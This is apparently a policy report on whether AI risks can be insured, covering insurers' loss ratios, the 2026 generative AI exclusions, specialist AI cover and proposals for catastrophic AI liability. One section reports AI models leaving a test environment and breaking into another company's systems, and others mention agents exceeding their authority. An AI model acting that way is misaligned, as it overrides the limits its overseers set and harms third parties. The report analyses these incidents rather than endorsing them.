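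Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, concluded from the insurance industry's response to September 11 that many of Beck's claims about insurability were wrong. They also found that insurers' own decisions under uncertainty could cause shortages of cover. Johnson notes that insurers may accept a supposedly uninsurable risk when competition is fierce or investment returns are high, so their willingness to cover a risk can change even when the danger has not.

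These errors can make a refusal weak evidence that a harm is unbounded. Suppose, for example, that 5 of 100 new risks have no practical bound, and that insurers refuse 4 of those 5 and 40 of the other 95. Of the 44 risks they refuse, 4 are unbounded, or about 9%. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a harm is unbounded from 5% to about 9%, but the harm is still much more likely to be bounded.

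### How well have insurers priced catastrophes?

Trout's 2025 review rates insurers' judgment more favourably. It covers cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and relies partly on loss ratios, which are claims paid as a percentage of premiums earned. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, while one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

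In 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, the loss ratio for US cyber insurance was only 32.4%. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and those ratios rarely exceeded about 130%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 but later returned to their earlier levels. Trout attributes the rise mainly to the pandemic, which moved office work into poorly secured homes and gave criminals new ways to deceive people.

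The review also finds that nuclear insurance has been profitable. The US pool's ratings of individual plants agree with regulators' reports and with a safety index from the industry's own inspectors. The pool's insurers have passed less of the risk to reinsurers over time, which suggests growing confidence.

Trout concludes that insurers cope well with "known unknowns", risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, but fail with "unknown unknowns", risks they have not considered. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic, for example, but many property and cyber insurers had not. He adds that governments and other institutions were often just as surprised.

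The loss ratios are weaker evidence of insurers' skill than they appear. NotPetya's largest claims were made under property policies, so the 2017 cyber insurance figures mostly exclude them. Trout's explanation also fits the 2020 surge poorly, because claims from ransomware, a known risk that insurers had underpriced, had begun to surprise them in 2019, before the pandemic.

Insurers can learn very little about rare events from loss ratios. Suppose insurers collect $100 million a year in premiums in a line of business and pay $50 million in ordinary claims, but once every 50 years on average they must also pay $10 billion for a catastrophe. Their expected claims are $250 million a year, so they are charging less than half of what they need. Yet there is an 82% chance that a decade will pass without a catastrophe, and the loss ratio will then be 50% every year.

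Exclusions and policy limits can also make underwriting look better than it was. The German nuclear insurance pool had a stake of tens of millions of euros in the Fukushima plant's cover. Its chief executive told Deutsche Welle that the pool would pay nothing because the policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. A disaster that cost TEPCO trillions of yen therefore had no effect on the pool's loss ratio. Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect nuclear insurers and that exclusions have contributed to cyber insurers' profits.

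Insurers also sometimes have relevant information before a disaster but do not act on what it implies about the largest losses, and it is easy to conclude wrongly afterwards that nobody had recognised the risk. The 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center had already shown insurers that terrorists could attack it. AIG, which is outside Trout's review, had noticed that mortgage lending was deteriorating but left in place the protection it had sold.

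Still, Trout's distinction suggests that an explicit exclusion at least shows that insurers have noticed a risk. If a policy does not mention the risk, it may be cheap because insurers have overlooked it.

### What would be stronger evidence?

A refusal would be better evidence of the size of a harm if insurers refused at any price, because expensive capital would then be a less likely explanation. If they still refused after decades of accident data, missing data would also be a less likely explanation. If they refused even after a government had taken on the highest layer of losses, they could hardly be refusing in order to get that help.

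Once someone else covers the highest layer of losses, the size of the worst case no longer affects what the insurer might pay. If the insurer still refused to cover the remaining layers, that would suggest that accidents were frequent, correlated or impossible to assess. The refusal would be a serious warning about the technology, but not direct evidence that the harm from the worst accident had no limit.

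Nuclear insurers appear willing to offer higher limits at some price. According to World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, insurers have suggested that they could provide a further $10 billion to $15 billion for catastrophic accidents, at 0.1 to 0.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be $8 million to $16 million a year for a reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours. The offer depends on a tighter definition of nuclear damage, without injury claims that can arrive up to 30 years after an accident, so legal uncertainty is part of the reason insurers limit their cover. The association represents the nuclear industry and has an interest in showing that cover is affordable.

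Inquirer's *Nuclear dilemma* reports an estimate that insuring the full risk of nuclear power would add about €2 to the price of a kilowatt-hour in Germany, when customers were paying about €0.22. No utility could sell electricity at that price, so a premium that high would have much the same effect as a refusal to insure.

Prices for successive layers of coverage would be more informative than an insurer's yes or no. Radetzki and Radetzki pass on a suggestion to sell nuclear catastrophe bonds in $10 billion slices, one for losses from $9 billion to $19 billion, another from $19 billion to $29 billion, and so on. Investors would accept less extra interest on the higher slices because fewer accidents would reach them. How quickly the extra interest fell from slice to slice would show how heavy investors thought the tail was. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the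 expected loss on the slice starting at $19 billion is 57% of that on the slice starting at $9 billion, compared with 31% if the exponent is 2. Investors could be wrong, as AIG was about mortgages.

Estimating a harm directly is usually better than inferring its size from an insurer's refusal. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission's study of a reactor accident gave a worst case of $7 billion, which nobody could have worked out from the insurers' $60 million limit. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares possible losses with insurers' capital and concludes that private markets could bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but not the collapse of critical infrastructure or other harm on the scale of a whole society. Direct estimates have limits too. Taylor (2008), in *Catastrophes and insurance*, says computer models have made many extreme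 risks measurable but expects them to fall short for new global threats, such as those from biotechnology.

### Harm that leaves nobody to pay or claim

Compensation requires someone who can pay and someone who can receive the money. Beck (2006) argues in *Living in the world risk society* that modern societies accepted accidents because they believed they could compensate for them, and that this breaks down when harm is irreversible. He cites the insurance scholar François Ewald, who thinks precaution must then replace compensation. The breakdown is partly a matter of degree. Money can help people leave a city that the sea has permanently flooded, even if it cannot restore the city, but it cannot help anyone after a disaster that kills everyone.

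Insurance premiums would not reflect the risk of human extinction, because no one would be left to file a claim. Suppose a technology has a 1% annual chance of an accident that costs $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of one that kills everyone. Expected insurance claims are $100 million a year, all from the smaller accident. If a new design halves the chance of the smaller accident but doubles the chance of extinction, expected claims fall to $50 million a year. An insurer that priced only its own losses would charge less for the more dangerous design.

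An insurer could promise unlimited compensation for human extinction and expect to profit, because nobody would survive to collect. Its willingness to sell the policy would therefore not indicate how great the danger is. If it refused to cover a technology, it would presumably be worried about smaller accidents that left people able to sue.

Trout points out that governments, which would fund a backstop, are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so the prospect of compensating victims gives them no financial reason to prevent such a disaster.

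A government could still put a price on the risk in advance. If it valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone would have an expected cost of $80 billion a year, even before counting future generations. Charging a company that much might make it more careful or stop it from operating, but the money could never compensate the victims. The charge would also depend almost entirely on the estimated probability, which nobody could correct using past claims.

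## What insurers cover and exclude for AI in 2026

Most AI losses so far have been far from catastrophic. Air Canada had to pay a passenger C$812 after its chatbot gave wrong information. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when criminals used deepfake video to impersonate its executives. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over what it says are false statements in AI-written search summaries. Insurers could cover losses of this size, but many are now arranging to exclude them.

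### Policies that do not mention AI

Companies that use AI mostly rely on "silent" coverage, meaning ordinary liability, professional or cyber policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not address AI in September 2026.

The problem is greatest for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as moving money or changing records with little supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in conventional policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The study's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist AI cover and would benefit if customers thought their existing policies were inadequate. But the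 reinsurance broker Lockton Re also concluded, in February 2026, that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

Underwriters may also be too optimistic about how well their policyholders manage AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, so they don't prove that the underwriters were wrong. But few insurers collect data on how policyholders use AI, so the Lloyd's underwriters were mostly giving opinions.

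### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafted the 2006 virus exclusion, published optional generative AI exclusions in July 2025, with an edition date of January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
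| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. A builder might ask a chatbot to check one calculation for a balcony and do everything else by hand. If the balcony later collapsed, the insurer could refuse the whole claim under CG 40 47 by arguing that the injuries arose out of generative AI. A court might disagree, since judges often read exclusions narrowly, as they did in Merck's case. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects coverage disputes under the new exclusions.

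The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional liability policies and for policies that protect directors and pension plan managers. It removes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If a client accuses an accountant of letting a chatbot prepare a faulty tax return, the insurer could refuse to pay for the accountant's defence even if no chatbot was involved. The exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

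ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI. These would presumably settle whether the existing definition covers an agent that takes a harmful action rather than writing something harmful. Some insurers have already added autonomous agents to their definitions.

### Filing an exclusion is not the same as using it

More than 60 US insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The data company Insuraviews found a lower approval rate in filings from the first months of 2026, with just over 41% approved and less than 1% rejected, so most of the rest were probably still pending. When regulators objected, they usually thought the wording was too broad or did not define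 AI properly.

Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The same form filed in 40 states can produce 40 records. Insurers are allowed to attach an exclusion to policies in a state where it is in force, but the records don't show whether they have done so.

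Counts of filed AI exclusions do not show how many businesses have lost cover, because insurers may not use the forms they file. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that insurers often want an exclusion ready in case a risk gets worse, and may then apply it only to the customers that worry them most. AIG obtained permission for an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

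The counts also leave out insurers that do not need state approval for their policy wording, and these insurers often cover the more unusual risks. Some cyber and professional policies still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy limit, and such a cap would not be counted as an exclusion.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews examined were for umbrella and excess policies, which sit above a company's primary policy. Suppose a company has a $5 million primary policy that doesn't mention AI and $45 million of excess cover that excludes it. If an AI error leads to a $20 million judgment, the company collects $5 million and pays the other $15 million itself. It may have checked only its primary policy and believed it was covered.

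### The Geneva Association's scoring

Insurers' caution is consistent with how generative AI performs on Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, found that three criteria stood out as problems:

- The maximum possible loss is too large, because faulty or malicious code could disrupt services across the economy.
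- The average loss is high, because a single incident can lead to large fines or damage a company's reputation.
- Information is too unequal, because an insurer can't easily check how a customer uses AI or whether its safeguards work.

CSIS summarises the Geneva Association's scoring inconsistently, listing loss frequency as a failure in one passage and average loss in another. The original scoring supports the second version. The Geneva Association considers frequency hard to estimate at present, but expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from. It also calls the scoring subjective and open to debate.

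The evidence for unequal information is the strongest of the three. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, companies that used generative AI heavily or had experienced a serious failure were more interested in buying cover. This is consistent with adverse selection, although a company may also learn from a bad experience that it needs insurance. More than 90% of respondents wanted AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

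Uncertainty about the average loss is a weaker reason to refuse cover. Known losses range from Air Canada's C$812 to more than $1 billion, so insurers have little idea what a typical claim will cost. But a policy limit makes both the average and the maximum loss less of a problem, unless many customers claim at once.

These scores apply to generative AI in general, from a marketing chatbot to a medical adviser. The Geneva Association thinks older kinds of AI, which make predictions within a narrow task, meet the criteria fairly well.

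The same report includes a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy, adapted from one that the broker Aon published in 2023. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and presents the chart as showing insurers' retreat. That seems wrong, because the chart is based on work that predates the ISO exclusions by at least two years, and many of the combinations would be excluded even without AI. For example, insurance against employees' discrimination claims would not normally cover a product recall.

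### How much cover is for sale

The amounts that specialist insurers offer are small compared with the largest claims against AI developers.

| Cover or payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla's limit per customer | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC's limit per customer | Up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |

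Anthropic's settlement, which it agreed to pay from its own funds, is five times OpenAI's reported cover and 30 times AIUC's limit. A single legal dispute can therefore cost far more than the available insurance. The settlement is a poor guide to the likely cost of an accident, however, because the dispute concerned how Anthropic had obtained and used other people's work. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, has said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build the most advanced models. By contrast, a large company can often buy several billion dollars of property insurance.

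OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. A captive would pay claims with the developer's own money, apart from any reinsurance it bought. If a developer put $500 million into a captive without reinsurance and then lost a $2 billion lawsuit, the developer would still have to find the other $1.5 billion.

Developers also limit what their customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A company that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $10 million because of a fault in it could recover at most 2% of its loss. Several developers make an exception for copyright and other intellectual property claims, and promise to protect customers against them.

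These contracts shift losses towards the businesses that use AI, just as insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related losses from those businesses' policies. Large companies may be able to absorb the uninsured losses, but a small one could fail. But the liability cap binds only customers who agreed to it. A pedestrian injured by an AI-controlled machine could still sue the developer, but would have to show that the developer was legally responsible.

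### Three model providers

AI creates a serious accumulation risk because most policyholders rely on the same few developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A hospital, a law firm and a retailer may look unrelated to an underwriter, yet all three may use software built on the same model. They may not know this if they bought the software from a company other than the model's developer.

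Kalinich worries that one mistake by a provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If 1,000 customers each had a $25 million policy and claimed in full, insurers would owe $25 billion. That would probably strain the private market even though no single policy was large. The AIUC study describes a scenario in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage and insurers then suddenly withdraw cover, as they did after September 11, making the economic losses much larger.

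The 80% figure probably overstates how closely these losses are linked. Splitting customers among three providers is less risky than having them all rely on one, unless the providers' models share a flaw. Customers also use different versions of a model, give it different instructions and check its work in different ways. If one airline's chatbot wrongly promises passengers a refund, the same model may do no harm at other companies. Insurers have more reason to fear a provider's outage or a security hole, which could affect thousands of customers on the same day, however they use the model.

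The AIUC study recommends that insurers cover AI risks explicitly but, for now, exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This would make ordinary AI mistakes much easier to insure. It would also leave customers without cover for the failures that would affect the most of them, much as the Lloyd's clauses leave customers without cover for the largest state-backed cyberattacks.

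### Who would pay for an agent's break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. According to CSIS, none of that summer's incidents caused substantial harm, but it is unclear who would have paid if they had.

A victim would probably turn first to its own cyber insurer, if it had one. The insurer might pay for the investigation and repairs, then try to recover the money from the developer. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have relied on its usual liability cap of 12 months' fees. But Hugging Face also had no contractual promise to enforce, so it would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI was at fault. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help the wider community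 defend itself, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report.

The developer's own insurers might dispute the claim too. Coverage under some cyber and professional policies depends on the actions of a "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what an AI agent does on its own. Even when everyone agrees that the loss is insured, it may fall partly under several policies. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) proposes that insurers agree in advance how to divide such losses among cyber, product and professional cover, instead of relying on a single AI policy.

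### Are the fears exaggerated?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated. Good evidence supports this view for ordinary losses.

Many existing policies still cover AI losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, says that cyber or property insurance may cover a supply-chain disruption caused by an AI failure, and that directors' insurance may cover lawsuits accusing a company of overstating what its AI can do. Most AI lawsuits so far have involved familiar complaints, such as copyright infringement, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Generative AI lawsuits in the US rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but from a low base, since hardly anyone used the technology in 2021.

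Competition may also discourage insurers from excluding AI broadly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions rapidly but says that broad ones could make their policies harder to sell. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by placing insurance, so it has an interest in more coverage being available, but it also hears directly from customers who are deciding whether to renew.

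Some insurers now cover AI explicitly rather than exclude it. CFC added AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The cyber insurer Cowbell will start selling a standalone AI liability policy to small and medium-sized US businesses on January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

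Cowbell's policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. If a criminal tricks a company's AI agent into sending $300,000 to a fake supplier, the policy could pay for the investigation and for money the company cannot recover. It could also cover the usage charges if an agent gets stuck in a loop all weekend. Other parts of the policy may pay claims by people who suffer discrimination or physical injury.

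These products still leave large gaps. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-regulated insurer that restores the coverage the ISO forms remove for contractors. AXA XL's AI extension covers companies that develop or run their own models but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo, another specialist, did not insure developers when it launched. Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor companies' AI agents and insure the remaining risk, raised $10 million in October 2026 (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026), less than half the limit on one Armilla policy.

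Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to underwriters, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She may be right about the policy wording, but the filings can't show how quickly actual cover is disappearing.

Abraham and Sharkey's optimism seems reasonable for claims of up to tens of millions of dollars. There is much less evidence that the market can cover a developer against losses in the billions. Deloitte has predicted that AI insurance could be a $4.7 billion market worldwide by 2032, about half of what US cyber insurers already collect in premiums, but a single catastrophe could cost several times Deloitte's figure.

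### What US liability policy leaves unsettled

The Trump administration has generally preferred liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9, 2026, the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

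Existing law does not clearly assign liability when an AI agent causes a loss. Suppose a bank uses an agent that a software company built on a developer's model, and the agent sends customers' money to the wrong accounts. The bank chose what the agent could do, the software company designed the agent, and the developer trained the model. Courts have few precedents for dividing the blame among them or for deciding how careful each should have been. Legal experts also doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the government to hold companies responsible.

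Liability insurance for AI developers is hard to price because it is unclear whether courts will blame the developer or its customer, such as a bank. Depending on how they rule, the developer's insurer could owe anything from nothing to billions. The uncertainty also weakens the deterrent effect that the administration is counting on, because a developer that expects its customers to take the blame has less reason to spend money on safety. Even a clear rule holding developers liable would do little to deter one that could not pay. The accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September endorses outside auditors and safety precautions, but it is not binding, so it cannot oblige them to carry insurance or hold enough money to compensate victims.

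The task force changed its approach in November. At a White House meeting on the 12th, officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The officials feared that the threat of penalties was discouraging companies from reporting serious incidents.

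The recommendation concerned action by regulators, so it would not by itself stop an injured person from suing. It could make AI easier to insure if companies report more accidents and near misses. But insurers would benefit only if agencies shared those reports with them, and a company might still hide an incident from its regulator if it thought victims could use the report in court.

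## Proposals for covering catastrophic AI losses

An insurer cannot price a developer's liability for an AI catastrophe without knowing what the developer would owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes settling this in advance with rules adapted from nuclear power. The rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid.

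Under Trout's proposal, the developer of a model would be strictly and exclusively liable, so victims could sue it without proving carelessness but could not sue a hospital or bank that used the model. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. Trout wants the cap to be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, but he argues that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

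A cap that high has little effect unless the developer also carries a lot of insurance. A developer with $50 billion of assets and $2 billion of cover could pay only about a quarter of a $200 billion judgment. Another reason Trout wants compulsory insurance is that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would give even an overconfident company a definite cost to consider.

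### A mandate designed to create a mutual

In his 2025 article, Trout argues that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If thousands of businesses each had to buy about $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would compete for customers and learn about the risk mostly from claims as they came in. The largest developers would use their captives, which are insurers they own.

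He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, which would cover only catastrophes and have limits of about $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude the collapse of critical infrastructure, biological or nuclear harm, or failures that spread among AI agents. Captive insurers would not satisfy the requirement, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

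Ordinary insurers probably would not sell this much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars in cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

The requirement would therefore push developers to form a mutual, as the nuclear utilities did. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to cover alone. Developers should prefer the mutual because it would return any surplus to them. It could also borrow their engineers and fund safety research that benefits every developer.

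Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with common practice. Trout favours strict liability partly because it removes this incentive.

A mutual with five members would also have very little diversification. If one member claimed the full $2 billion, an equal split would cost each member $400 million. If a shared flaw led all five to claim, the mutual would owe $10 billion and, without reinsurance, could raise it only from the same five companies.

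### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of disaster even when no disaster occurs. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that might have been far worse, a court would award the victims punitive damages based on the risk the developer took, in addition to compensation.

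In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of a system that might cause a million deaths, with a probability of 0.01%, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 0.0001%. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected cost would be $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second. The court could then add $81 billion to a judgment for, say, $10 million of actual harm.

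Even that might be too little. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If only one in ten such systems caused a smaller accident that reached court, the award in that case would have to be $810 billion. No developer could pay that, so the proposal runs into the judgment-proof problem it was meant to solve. It works better for smaller risks, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, which would add $80 million.

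Weil concedes part of this limitation in the comments under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal, where he says the proposal would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so they would have to convince an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it.

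Developers might also eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award higher damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

US courts could not easily adopt this proposal on their own. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In the example, that ratio is 8,100 to 1. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

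Trout objects that courts' estimates would vary so widely that a developer might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they do not consistently err in one direction. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that any programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is.

The second point is fair, but random errors would still weaken deterrence. A developer saves up to $50 billion if a jury sets damages $50 billion too low, but a developer that is already bankrupt loses nothing more if the jury sets them $50 billion too high.

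### Making competitors pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other leading developers pay any damages that the responsible developer cannot. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that make US insurers pay a failed competitor's claims. Suppose an AI system causes $100 billion of damage and its developer can pay only $30 billion. If a formula assigned the four other developers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining $70 billion, they would owe $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion.

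The threat of such bills would give developers a strong reason to monitor each other and share safety tools. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could agree on safety practices. They might also form a mutual to insure against their new liability.

In the simplest version, competitors would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own resources. This keeps the company's own incentive as strong as before. But Friedman notes that the company's bankruptcy could do harm if it was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company bought its assets. Having competitors start paying earlier would avoid this, perhaps with their payments treated as loans.

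The formula for dividing the bill would be hard to get right. Friedman mentions computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI. These mostly measure a developer's size, so a careful company and a careless one of equal size might owe the same. The federal fee for nuclear cover had the same weakness because it was based on a reactor's power. The bills could also cause a chain of bankruptcies, because the basic rule doesn't cap what each developer owes, as nuclear law does for each reactor.

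### Bonds that pay in a disaster

Catastrophe bonds collect the money for losses before a disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that AI developers sponsor these bonds. Investors' money would be held in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage.

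The essay assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. At the same rates, $20 billion of cover would cost them $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year.

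A bond needs a trigger that investors and victims can both rely on. A court judgment would be accurate but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to real harm. Reti and Weil suggest using both, so that the event would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it.

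Each developer's payments would also depend on an independent safety index, which does not yet exist. A developer would have to disclose information about its models and accept outside audits. *AI Risk Bonds* (2026), by Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, applies a similar idea to unpredictable behaviour by today's systems.

Investors might lose money on AI catastrophe bonds just as their technology shares were falling, which makes these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. But the cash would be set aside in advance, so victims would not depend on the developer staying solvent, as AIG's customers depended on AIG. Reti and Weil think that if the bonds could not be sold at plausible prices, this would suggest a greater danger than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not know enough to judge. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that catastrophe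 bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover and still require someone to assess the risk.

### A state indemnity priced by survey

Trout's other 2024 proposal would have the government cover developers directly against losses that private insurers cannot bear. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts would estimate their probability. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1%, the fee for that risk would be about $100 million, and if they put it at 1%, the fee would be $1 billion.

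The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but want low fees. Trout would encourage honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

For example, the survey might ask whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If 40% of experts say yes but the typical prediction was that 25% would, the score for "yes" is ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The score for "no" is ln(60/75), or about −0.22. Experts with higher scores receive more money, and the method also rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers.

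Honesty is rewarded because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will expect more colleagues to be worried than the group as a whole predicts. To that expert, the honest answer seems the most likely to be surprisingly common. This holds only if the expert believes most others are also answering honestly.

A developer could still gain more from a low fee than from a high score. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, make independent experts the large majority, and fine anyone who colluded. However, the method rewards sincere opinions whether or not they are correct, so it will not reveal a mistake that most experts share.

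The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project receives no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, although companies could abuse it by secretly funding each other's projects.

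### A tower for a $100 billion loss

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, combines several of these ideas in a coverage tower. Insurers would pay first, then a mutual of developers and perhaps catastrophe bonds, and the government would cover the largest losses. In exchange, the government could charge premiums and require better security and more disclosure. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private evaluator could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

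This July 2026 report gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, and describes the proportions of its AI tower as illustrative. CSIS appears to misread the report as sketching an AI tower with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The "low tens of billions" may come from the report's separate estimate of what private markets could bear.

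CSIS's amounts are still useful as an example. Suppose an AI disaster causes $100 billion of damage and five developers share a $20 billion pool equally.

| | Illustrative AI tower | US nuclear scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | Up to $15.8 billion |
| Members of the pool | 5 developers | 95 reactors |
| Most that each member owes | $4 billion | $166 million |
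| Rest of a $100 billion loss | $79.5 billion from the state | No money committed in advance |

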